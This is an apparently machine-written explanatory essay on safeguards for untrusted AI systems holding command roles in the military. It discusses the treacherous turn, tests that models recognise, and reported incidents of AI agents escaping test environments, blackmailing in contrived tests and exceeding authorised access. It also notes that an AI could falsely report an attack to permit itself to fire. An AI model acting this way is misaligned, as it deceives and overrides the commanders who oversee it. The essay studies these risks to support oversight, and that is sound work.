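# Safeguards for untrusted AI systems in military command

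## What it means for an AI system to hold a command role

Military command is the authority to decide what armed forces do and with what means, and the responsibility for the result. Computers have helped with that work for decades, mostly by calculating and displaying information. Large language models can also read reports and write plans in ordinary prose, and the United States now uses them for work that officers used to do, such as proposing targets. An AI system holds a command role when it drafts, chooses or issues orders that others carry out. Such a system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims other than those its operators intend. Whether a commander can use it despite this risk depends first on how much authority the role carries.

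### Orders, intent and delegated authority

An order is an instruction that a subordinate has a duty to carry out because of who gave it. A full order describes the situation, the task, the units and supplies, the timing and the means of reporting back. Orders go out of date fast, so commanders add a statement of intent, which explains in a few sentences the operation's purpose and the result it should produce. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge, but the bridge has already fallen. A captain who knows that the purpose was to keep enemy armour off the eastern road can act without waiting for new instructions. American officers call this practice mission command. A September 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks describes it as centralised planning, decentralised execution and clear intent. Its test of mission command is whether subordinates still carry out the intent when they lose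 contact with headquarters.

Above the smallest units, a commander works through a staff. Staff officers collect intelligence, count stocks, work out options and draft orders, but authority stays with the commander, who approves the orders. A commander can also delegate authority by giving a subordinate the right to decide certain things without asking, usually within stated limits. For example, a battery captain may have authority to fire at incoming missiles but not at crewed aircraft. The commander remains responsible for what the subordinate does with that authority.

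Formally, no machine has a place in the chain of command. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order on AI in national security, describes the chain as a succession of "individuals". The term "command role" therefore refers to what a system does and implies no rank. A system can hold such a role even when every official document names a human as the commander.

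### Four roles in one air-defence sector

An invented case illustrates the differences. A colonel commands a sector with an airfield and a town. She has three radars, a supply depot, 30 lorries and two missile batteries. The northern battery has 16 interceptors left and the southern one has 40. An AI system receives the radar tracks, stock counts and road reports. One evening, intelligence suggests that drones and cruise missiles will attack before dawn.

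As an adviser, the system ranks options and estimates the losses under each. It gives the colonel three: send 12 interceptors north by road overnight, pull the northern battery back so that it covers only the town, or leave the stocks where they are, using guns against the drones and saving the northern interceptors for cruise missiles. The colonel picks one or none, and her staff write the orders. Software that ranks targets or courses of action for a human who formally decides is usually called a decision-support system.

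As a planner, the system drafts orders for the colonel to sign. She asks for the northern battery to have more interceptors, and a minute later she has a movement order for the convoy, a schedule for the radars and new firing instructions for both batteries. The decision to send more interceptors is still hers, but her signature also approves many smaller decisions made by the system, such as which of two roads the lorries take and when the middle radar shuts down for maintenance. A staff officer used to make these smaller decisions and could explain them.

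A delegate issues orders itself, within limits. The colonel might allow the system to move up to 20 interceptors a night, change convoy times, and order the batteries to engage drones and missiles inside a marked zone, but not to order fire on crewed aircraft or relocate a battery. Inside those limits, its orders go straight to the crews. She can countermand an order if she notices it in time. Unlike a planner's orders, a delegate's take effect even if nobody looks at them.

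When the system gives orders to people, they can still question them. A battery captain told to send away most of her missiles on the eve of a raid will probably ring the colonel. That protection is lost when the system commands other machines, such as uncrewed launchers, driverless lorries and reconnaissance drones. The colonel states her intent, to keep the airfield open and the town covered, and the system turns it into tasks. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) gives a very similar example, in which an agent is instructed to maintain air superiority over a sector. An agent here is a language model joined to tools and a memory so that it can plan and act in steps. It could produce its own sub-goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, and reorder them as soon as a new radar track appears, without waiting for a human.

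An AI system can hold different roles for different matters. For example, a colonel may want only advice from the system on when to fire, but be happy to let it manage supply. This also gives the system some control over firing, even though supply seems harmless, because the system decides which batteries receive ammunition.

### What AI systems do in practice

In the best-documented American case, the AI system acted as an adviser. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude in the 2026 war with Iran. They write that the command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a figure they take from the Washington Post. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*,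 are more cautious, saying that Claude was "reportedly" integrated into Maven. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use, the Pentagon has since cleared other companies' models for its most secret networks, so Claude is unlikely to remain the only example.

How far the software went beyond proposing targets is harder to establish. Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate what such systems can do, though their example is not a record of what happened over Iran. Analysts ask for targets, and the system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the system produces a new option from whatever is already in the air and shows that the available bomb has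 a larger blast radius. The officers and a military lawyer weigh that against letting the target escape. By the end, the system has moved from ranking to something close to planning. Present technology makes this planner role plausible, but there is much less public evidence for it than for the adviser role.

The Pentagon denies that its systems go any further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes an official statement that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". According to the same report, in April the Pentagon quietly revised its doctrine manual on joint targeting, the procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. In the colonel's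 sector, that is the step from planner to delegate. The chapter does not authorise any particular system, but officers can see from it that the Joint Staff expects this shift.

Several programmes point the same way but are still plans. Army Cyber Command, which runs the US Army's hacking operations, has an early-stage programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reports on documents about it that the command circulated to potential contractors. They describe agents that would move through computer networks on their own and "neutralize" targets there. The documents are evidence of what the Army wants to buy, but not that it has used such agents. These agents would mostly act rather than give orders, so the programme would involve machines commanding machines only if some agents assigned tasks to others.

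In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon likewise promises agents for battle management, and Davidovic cites a $100 million prize for software that would let officers direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far any of this work has progressed. She finds no public evidence that even Lattice, the defence company Anduril's battle-management platform, has a language-model agent at its core. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

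A human officer would lead the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, despite its name. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts by October 2027. The War on the Rocks commentary argues that officers should command AI agents as they command troops, with the human retaining all authority and responsibility for risk. The first-hand experience behind it comes from a hobby project that uses a few dozen agents on home computers to find underpriced hardware. That experience is weak evidence about commanding agents in an air-defence sector under attack.

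Someone has to monitor an AI system after it enters service, whatever role it holds. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about such monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

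### How much a signature decides

Officially, a human makes the decision. That may well be true in the narrow sense, but it leaves open how much of the decision is still to be made by the time the human is involved.

Suppose that a good staff with enough time could have found twenty workable plans where the system gave the colonel three. She chooses freely among those three, but the system has already ruled out the other seventeen. If all three send a convoy down the eastern road, the convoy will take that road whichever plan she picks. A misaligned system would only need to include the feature it wanted in every option, without having to persuade her of anything.

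The officer's grounds for choosing also come from the system, which estimated the losses, counted the stocks and judged the roads. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such software structures the decision before the human enters it. Davidovic extends the argument back to the gathering of evidence. An agent picks which sensor to point where and decides when it has seen enough. It also interprets what it gathers. If a drone camera shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request fits neither, the agent decides what the mismatch means. An officer who then sees "enemy convoy" on a screen is approving a conclusion without seeing the parts of it that could be contested. Davidovic concludes that some language-model agents have no justifiable place in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. Her argument is philosophical and rests on how agents work, not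 on measurements of how officers behave.

Commanders have always relied on subordinates to choose what to show them, and a general's signature has never meant that the general thought of everything. But the intelligence, supply and operations officers on a human staff are different people with partly separate information, and they can contradict each other in front of the commander. When one AI system does all three jobs, a bias in it will affect the threat estimate, the stock count and the plan in consistent ways, so comparing them won't reveal it.

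The colonel's signature still has some value, because she can refuse a draft, ask for something else, or notice that a route crosses ground she knows to be flooded. It is hard to tell from the record how much her review helps. If she signs 97 drafts out of 100 unchanged, that is equally consistent with an excellent system under an alert colonel and with a colonel who has stopped reading. Kane and Chaudhry worry about the second case, because people tend to defer to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. Her review matters most on the rare bad draft, and the approval rate cannot show how she handles those.

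### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on machines and the use of force is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service.

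The directive does not cover decision-support systems, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and software that ranks targets does not fire at them. In the colonel's sector, the directive covers the launchers but not the lorries, since it also excludes unarmed platforms. Nor does it cover the system that advises her which battery should have the interceptors. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon widens the gap. Such a weapon may find potential targets and cue them to an operator, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select. An officer who accepts the first target on a list drawn up by software has therefore, on paper, selected that target.

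Two more exclusions affect the cases above. Cyberspace capabilities are exempt, so the directive would not cover ECHOTRIBBLE. The senior approvals also do not apply to autonomous weapons that defend an occupied installation against sudden or massed attack, if they engage only materiel targets and an operator supervises and can stop them. This is because a massed raid may leave no time to approve each shot. If the colonel's system took direct control of her launchers, and the Pentagon treated the combination as one autonomous weapon, it might therefore still go into service without the senior review.

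*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes closing the gap by counting the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support, make a named officer accountable for each engagement, and require a human to review every target the software proposes. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, but neither phrase specifies how much of the work behind a decision a human must do.

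On 5 June 2026 the White House memorandum gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum asks for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but its instruction to update the directive does not mention decision support. Fearing that haste would loosen the rules, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect troops if the update shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. The revision was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for a more modest update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Whether the Pentagon has issued it since is unconfirmed, and the 2023 text remains the latest whose wording is certain.

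### Untrusted systems and four safeguards

Unless a signature or the directive guarantees control, a commander has to ask what would happen if the system worked against her. An untrusted system is one that is capable enough to do serious harm and that nobody has shown to be aligned. Current tests cannot establish what a capable system is aiming at, so the term covers loyal systems as well as treacherous ones. A trusted system is one that its operators judge unlikely to work against them, usually because it is less capable.

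Four safeguards might let the colonel use an untrusted system anyway. She can limit its affordances, the actions it is able to take regardless of its instructions, for instance by giving it no data link to the southern battery. She can screen its orders with a monitor, a trusted system or a person that scores each order before anyone carries it out. When an order looks suspicious, she can resample by having the same system produce the order again and comparing the results. She can also audit the system by examining a sample of orders and their records after execution. A monitor's quality depends on its detection rate, the share of harmful orders it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound orders it flags. Whenever the colonel holds back an order or withdraws the system's authority, she needs a fallback, someone or something else to command in the meantime.

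Tempo and secrecy make all of this harder in a war than in an office. Tempo is the rate at which a force must decide and act relative to its enemy, and a check that takes ten minutes is useless against missiles that arrive in six. Secrecy limits the information available for checking orders. Armed forces keep their most sensitive knowledge in compartments, bodies of secret information open only to people or systems specifically admitted to them. A monitor outside the compartment may see a convoy take a strange detour and be unable to tell whether the cause is sabotage or a warning about an ambush. The question is therefore whether, and for which of the four roles, the four safeguards can still stop or contain harmful orders when there is little time to check them and few people or systems may know the reasons for them.

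## The argument for treating a capable AI commander as untrusted

A commander can have good reason to distrust a capable AI system that has never done anything wrong. Training may give the system aims that its developers did not intend. If the system also understands its situation, it has reason to work well until it holds enough authority to get what it wants. Aligned and misaligned systems would then build up equally good records. Tests may not distinguish them either, because no test reproduces the moment when the system holds real authority. The argument shows that a good record is weak evidence of alignment, not that a particular system is misaligned. Each step is open to dispute, and some steps have better evidence than others.

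### How training can produce the wrong aim

Engineers write conventional software as explicit rules, which they can trace to find out what a program will do. Developers instead train a language model by adjusting up to trillions of numbers until its outputs score well, and they cannot simply read its aims from those numbers. Here, a system has an aim if its choices keep pushing towards the same outcome when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings or a conscious plan.

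*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes two ways for training to go wrong. Sometimes the score rewards something slightly different from what the developers want. In one experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. In other cases the score is right, but the intended aim coincides with something else throughout training, so the system may learn the wrong one. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end.

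An air-defence system could fail in the same way as the coin-seeking agent. If the airfield was the main target in every training exercise, the system might learn to defend airfields, even though its developers wanted it to defend whatever the commander's intent specified. Nobody would notice the difference until the colonel told it to put the town first.

CNAS adds that developers now rely more on rewarding models for completed tasks, which also rewards any shortcut the scoring fails to catch. Models that learn to cheat on such scores can become more prone to sabotage and deception elsewhere. However, some later OpenAI and Anthropic models were both more capable and better behaved. CNAS still thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use, because war produces situations unlike anything in training, and armed forces need secrecy, deception and violence from systems trained to be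 honest and harmless. This is plausible, but CNAS acknowledges that there has been little research on whether military settings make misbehaviour more likely.

### The treacherous turn

A misaligned system that made its aims obvious would soon lose its position. Suppose the colonel's system has an aim she would never approve. As an adviser it can only make suggestions, and she will replace it if they are bad. If it gives her excellent advice for a year, she may let it command both batteries. The system therefore has a better chance of achieving its own aim if it serves hers for now. The same holds for almost any aim, since a system usually can't achieve anything once its operators switch it off.

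Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its own aims without warning once it is strong enough. He imagines years in which smarter software leads to fewer accidents with driverless cars and less collateral damage from military robots. People infer that smarter AI is safer, which is true as long as the systems are too weak to gain from betrayal.

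A system can turn against its operators without having planned to. Bostrom also describes a system that aims to make its sponsor happy and does so by being helpful, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. In a military version, a system that has learned to keep reported losses low will protect the batteries well while that is the only way to do it. Once it also compiles the loss reports, it could falsify them instead. Because it was not pretending earlier, a search for signs of deception would have found nothing.

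The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) objects to the implications of this reasoning. If a treacherous AI would behave just as well as a friendly one, no amount of evidence could rule out treachery, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding. The blog accepts that Bostrom may be right, but suggests that a lot of reassuring evidence should make treachery considerably less probable. How much less depends on how often a misaligned system would reveal its misalignment.

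### What 200 good decisions prove

Suppose the colonel starts with a 5% probability that her system is misaligned, which is an invented figure because nobody knows the true one. The system then makes 200 sound decisions in a row. She can update her estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose there are 1,000 such systems, of which 50 are misaligned. If the misaligned ones behave exactly like the others until they get a chance to act on their own aims, all 1,000 will have perfect records after 200 decisions. The probability that the colonel's system is misaligned is therefore still 5%, because the colonel has learned that it is competent but nothing about its aims.

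Now suppose a misaligned system would slip visibly in 1% of decisions. Its chance of making 200 decisions without a slip is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Of the 50 misaligned systems, about 6.7 still have clean records, alongside all 950 aligned ones. The probability that a system with a clean record is misaligned is therefore 6.7 divided by 956.7, or about 0.7%. In general, if p is the starting probability of misalignment, s the chance of a slip per decision and n the number of decisions, the probability after a clean record is p(1 − s)ⁿ / [p(1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − p)].

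The colonel doesn't know which kind of misaligned system she might have. If half of the 50 misaligned systems would slip in 1% of decisions and the other half never would, 200 clean decisions lower the probability that hers is misaligned to 2.9%. Further clean decisions help less and less, because they only rule out systems that slip. Even an endless clean record leaves 25 misaligned systems among 975, or 2.6%.

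So the objection about evidence is partly right. A good record counts against misalignment, but only to the extent that misaligned systems are bad at hiding it. The calculation also overstates the strength of this evidence by assuming that aligned systems never make mistakes that look like sabotage. If aligned systems made such mistakes as often as misaligned systems showed signs of sabotage, a clean record would again leave the probability at 5%.

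The decisions also have to be ones in which a misaligned system would have something to gain. Most of the colonel's 200 decisions are probably about convoy times on quiet nights. Suppose a misaligned system would act against her only on nights when the airfield depended on it alone, and then only half the time. Two such nights without incident would cut the probability that the system is misaligned from 5% to 1.3%, but she would have to risk the airfield twice to learn this.

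### Tests and the moment of real authority

The colonel could get the same information more safely by giving the system simulated command of both batteries in an exercise, provided it can't tell the exercise from a real raid. If it can, the result may mislead her in either direction. *EvalDetectBench*, a 2026 benchmark that measures whether models recognise tests, points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences.

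*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured how much one sentence about testing changes a model's answers about war. In this September experiment, 20 language models from 13 families of developers played a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war and rated their willingness from 0 to 100. Each scenario gave low or high forecasts for the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, making 32 combinations. Every model judged each combination ten times as it stood and ten times with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

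The sentence cut the models' average willingness to start a war from 20.72 to 7.29, a fall of 13.43 points (95% confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20). Willingness fell in all 20 models, with the smallest drop, 5.41 points, in Gemini 3.5 Flash. In Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it fell from 26.83 to 0.06, so that model refused war under almost any forecast.

The sentence telling the models of a test also changed which forecasts mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims on the other three. With it, civilian victims came first for 12 models and success for eight. Civilian victims moved up mainly because success and domestic support, the reasons for going to war, had less influence. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower spread of scores under the test sentence, the effect of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 standard deviations,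 and that of domestic support from 0.60 to 0.30. The effect of civilian victims barely changed, going from 0.81 to 0.88, which could be chance. Military victims and economic cost also mattered less.

Chupilkin states that the result "does not establish deception". A model may treat the sentence as a hint about the kind of answer the user wants. The sentence was also unusually blunt, "low" and "high" are crude descriptions of a war, and the models were a broad selection rather than a random sample. The experiment does show that an evaluator who mentions the purpose of a test can get answers that the same model would not otherwise give. This supports the claim that tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere, but it is not evidence of hidden aims.

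Results with subtler cues are mixed. CNAS reports that in some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more. *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests in which language models control simulated robots, found that each of its three open-weight (publicly downloadable) models acted unsafely less often when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it showed suspicion and in 39% of the others. Yet the paper also reports that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that this was a simulated test and that refusal might be the correct answer, but still carried out the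 instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

Evaluators already take the problem seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Anthropic's newest models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

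More realistic tests can narrow the gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 in imitations of ordinary use. Three measures of test awareness all came within 2.6 times their level in real use, far closer than in traditional alignment tests. But the colonel has less to imitate than a chatbot's developers do, because there has been no earlier raid in which the system commanded both batteries. A system with access to live radar, fuel returns and news may also be able to check whether a raid is real, and could wait until it was sure before misbehaving.

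### From contrived tests to real incidents

Sceptics object that the alarming results come from scenarios built to produce them. In the best-known example, researchers placed models in invented companies that planned to replace them. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. According to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), the researchers deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday use. Several later Claude models scored zero on the same test, though Anthropic warned that knowledge of the test might have influenced those scores. CNAS accepts that the scenarios are unrealistic but replies that a failure in a contrived setting still limits the assurance developers can give about other settings.

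Until 2026, the evidence came only from simulations. Between 11 and 13 July that year, OpenAI agents that were meant to be in an isolated test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, drawing on investigations by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 700 agents were involved, out of 1,206 that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July.

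Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reviews four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. User data was stolen and a business's records were deleted, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The same article reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its tests, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Gemini model breached three companies in May, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, some on American government websites, and said they had minimal real-world impact. In one case, a model sent the police an invented murder tip, which was treated as spam.

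These incidents are hard to turn into a rate. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, but such counts rise with publicity as well as with misbehaviour. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as its four. That is reassuring, but dividing four by 481 million would be misleading because many of those transcripts gave the model no chance to reach a real system. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed one of the four.

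These incidents do not look like a treacherous turn, because the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, though by unauthorised means, and did not wait until they were powerful. AND Magazine notes that the deception in the Hugging Face case targeted an automated scorer rather than people. The patient system Bostrom describes would have produced no incident, so these cases neither confirm nor refute his prediction. They do show that telling an agent its limits is not enough to keep it within them.

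In Anthropic's four cases, the evaluators had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. That makes Claude's conduct easier to excuse, but a command system that mistakes a real battle for an exercise could do great damage without any hostile aim.

### Why developers rate the risk as low

Developers who know these models best still rate the danger as low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", an estimate the company had raised because of the incidents. Three weeks later, the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low.

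Anthropic gives the reasoning in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, which bears directly on the treacherous turn. If that is right, the models resemble the clumsy systems in the colonel's calculation, and a clean record is some evidence that they can be trusted. The company also claims that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This claim is weaker, because the treacherous turn is a case in which experience with weaker systems misleads. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

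Outside review has been limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the argument using only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the review questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

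The colonel should give that judgment some weight, perhaps by starting below 5%. But the rating covers catastrophic harm from the models as Anthropic and its customers use them, and much of the analysis concerns use inside the company. The rating does not cover command of two missile batteries in a war. A system that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe might still send a convoy down the wrong road.

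### Ordinary error, enemy tampering and disloyal officers

A practical officer may object that software errors and enemy tampering are more likely dangers than misalignment. Software errors have already killed soldiers. CNAS reports that a timing fault stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile in 1991, and 28 Americans died. In 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. CNAS lists no comparable deaths from misalignment. Enemies also have a strong reason to tamper with a system that commands missiles.

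The officer is probably right about the likelihoods, at least for now, but many of the same precautions apply. A monitor can stop an order to strip the northern battery of missiles whether a bug, an enemy or the system's own aims produced it. Ordinary errors aren't timed to do harm, and a more capable system usually makes fewer of them. But a misaligned system may work against correction, and extra capability can make it more dangerous. Precautions that assume only random error may therefore fail when the colonel most needs them.

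An agent can also exceed its authority without an enemy's interference. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 286 tasks with limits on what the user had authorised. The agents broke those limits in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the software around it. On matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in their surroundings (17.6%). More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. The tasks were office and consumer work modelled on known cases of overreach, and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. The rates therefore can't be applied to a military headquarters, but they make it hard to attribute all overreach to tampering.

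Armed forces also give human officers command without proof that they are loyal, but they have more evidence about officers than about AI models. Officers have lived among other people for decades, have families and careers to lose, and resemble earlier officers whose behaviour is well known. They also differ from one another. Suppose that 20 sectors each have a human commander with an independent 5% chance of being disloyal. On average, one commander will be disloyal, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 90 million. If a single AI model with a 5% chance of being misaligned commands all 20 sectors, the average is the same, but there is a 5% chance that every sector has a misaligned commander. Real officers are not fully independent, as successful coups show, and copies of a model may not all act at once. Still, this concentration of risk is why CNAS recommends that agencies consider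 buying from at least two developers.

In other respects the AI system is easier to guard against than an officer. The colonel can restrict it, question it repeatedly, and read all its records. Few captains would accept this treatment from a commander who had no complaint against them.

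## Limiting which orders the system can give

The colonel can restrict her system without knowing its goals. If it cannot fire on a crewed aircraft, the pilot is safe from it whether or not it is loyal. This only holds if the system cannot break the limit. Soldiers could break most of the limits that armed forces place on them, so the colonel can't simply copy those limits.

### Instructions and restricted affordances

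A restricted affordance is an action that a system can't take because it lacks something the action requires, such as a data link, a password or a firing code. A system that is only instructed not to take an action is still able to take it. Suppose the colonel's system has a working link to the northern launchers and instructions not to fire on crewed aircraft. It can still fire on one unless the launchers require a code for that order, which the colonel keeps on paper in her pocket.

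Zhang and colleagues found in their tests that agents often break instructions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects that enforcing prohibitions on advanced agents will be far harder than directing them to specific tasks. This is probably because a prohibition has to cover every route to the forbidden result, while a task needs only one route that works. The missing code blocks every route that ends at the launcher, including routes the colonel never thought of.

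The system must not be able to reach the code or the device that checks it. A code stored on a network that the system can search offers little protection, and in July 2026 agents broke out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The limit also depends on the crews' discipline, because a crew that receives a firing order as text can obey it without a code. The colonel therefore has to train her crews to refuse any such order that has no code.

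### Limits that armed forces already use

Higher authority sets rules of engagement, which define when, where, against whom and with how much force a unit may fight. An air-defence commander sets a weapons control status within those rules. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, including unidentified aircraft.

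Changing the status has no physical effect on the launcher, so a crew on hold has the same missiles and controls as a crew on free. Only training, discipline and the threat of punishment keep the crew on hold from firing. Even on hold, a crew may fire in self-defence, which U.S. Air Force doctrine treats as a right inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. The doctrine leaves it to more detailed instructions whether a unit may also fire in defence of others. A human crew knows when it is under attack, but an AI system that writes the threat assessment can create its own permission to fire by falsely reporting an attack on the battery.

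Target approval levels determine who may approve a strike. A captain might be allowed to approve a strike on a launcher in an open field, but would need a general's approval if the same launcher were beside a hospital. These levels also usually depend on obedience, because the captain's missiles can be fired without the general's approval.

Limits of area, time and force are easier to build into equipment. Many naval guns have cut-outs that stop them from firing into their own ship, and a missile battery can't fire more missiles than are loaded on its launchers. A fire-control computer can also reject targets outside given coordinates or after a given hour. But the boundary has to be exact. The U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* (2023) deals with airspace under a set height, which belongs to the land commander. Drones have crowded this airspace, and planners have begun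 using terms such as "air littoral" for parts of it, although joint doctrine does not define them. Officers can settle over the radio what such a term covers, but a computer can't enforce the boundary until someone defines it.

The colonel could enforce some of the rules by limiting what the AI system can do, instead of relying on it to obey, if he put a simple computer between it and the launchers. The computer would store the current weapons control status, which the AI system could not change. Weapons hold is easy to enforce this way, but weapons tight is harder because it requires a judgment about whether a target is hostile, and the rule wouldn't constrain the AI system if the system made that judgment itself.

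### How a nuclear order reaches a weapon

Nuclear weapons have the most developed limits of this kind. By one account, American inspectors in Europe around 1960 found armed nuclear bombs on aircraft with allied pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot a pilot who took off without permission. The United States then developed locks for the weapons.

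*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how an order would now pass from the president to a weapon. The process starts with a warning of attack. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack. The Pentagon responded with guidance that called for two independent sources of warning based on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that one fault would be unlikely to cause a false warning from both.

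Only the president can authorise nuclear use. The president proves their identity with a card known as the biscuit. The duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a sequence of letters and the president gives the matching response, according to a War on the Rocks article on launch safeguards. The command centre then works with Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces, to produce an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order. They send it over several radio and satellite links at once in case some fail.

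Crews who receive an order check it against sealed authenticators, packets of time-sensitive codes that they have held since before the crisis. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must each confirm the order and act on it. The critical steps also use split knowledge, so no one person has enough information to complete them alone.

The last lock is the permissive action link, an electronic device that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without a code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Hays notes that the designers meant these locks to slow the process and leave time for human oversight. He describes them as the last technical safeguard on most American weapons, but War on the Rocks reports that on missiles in silos and submarines, the links are unlocked before the warheads are fitted. For those weapons, the barriers in a crisis are the crews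 and separate launch controls.

In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) argues that people confuse the two devices when they repeat the story that the launch code was once eight zeros. A code that everyone knew would have protected either device no better than an instruction.

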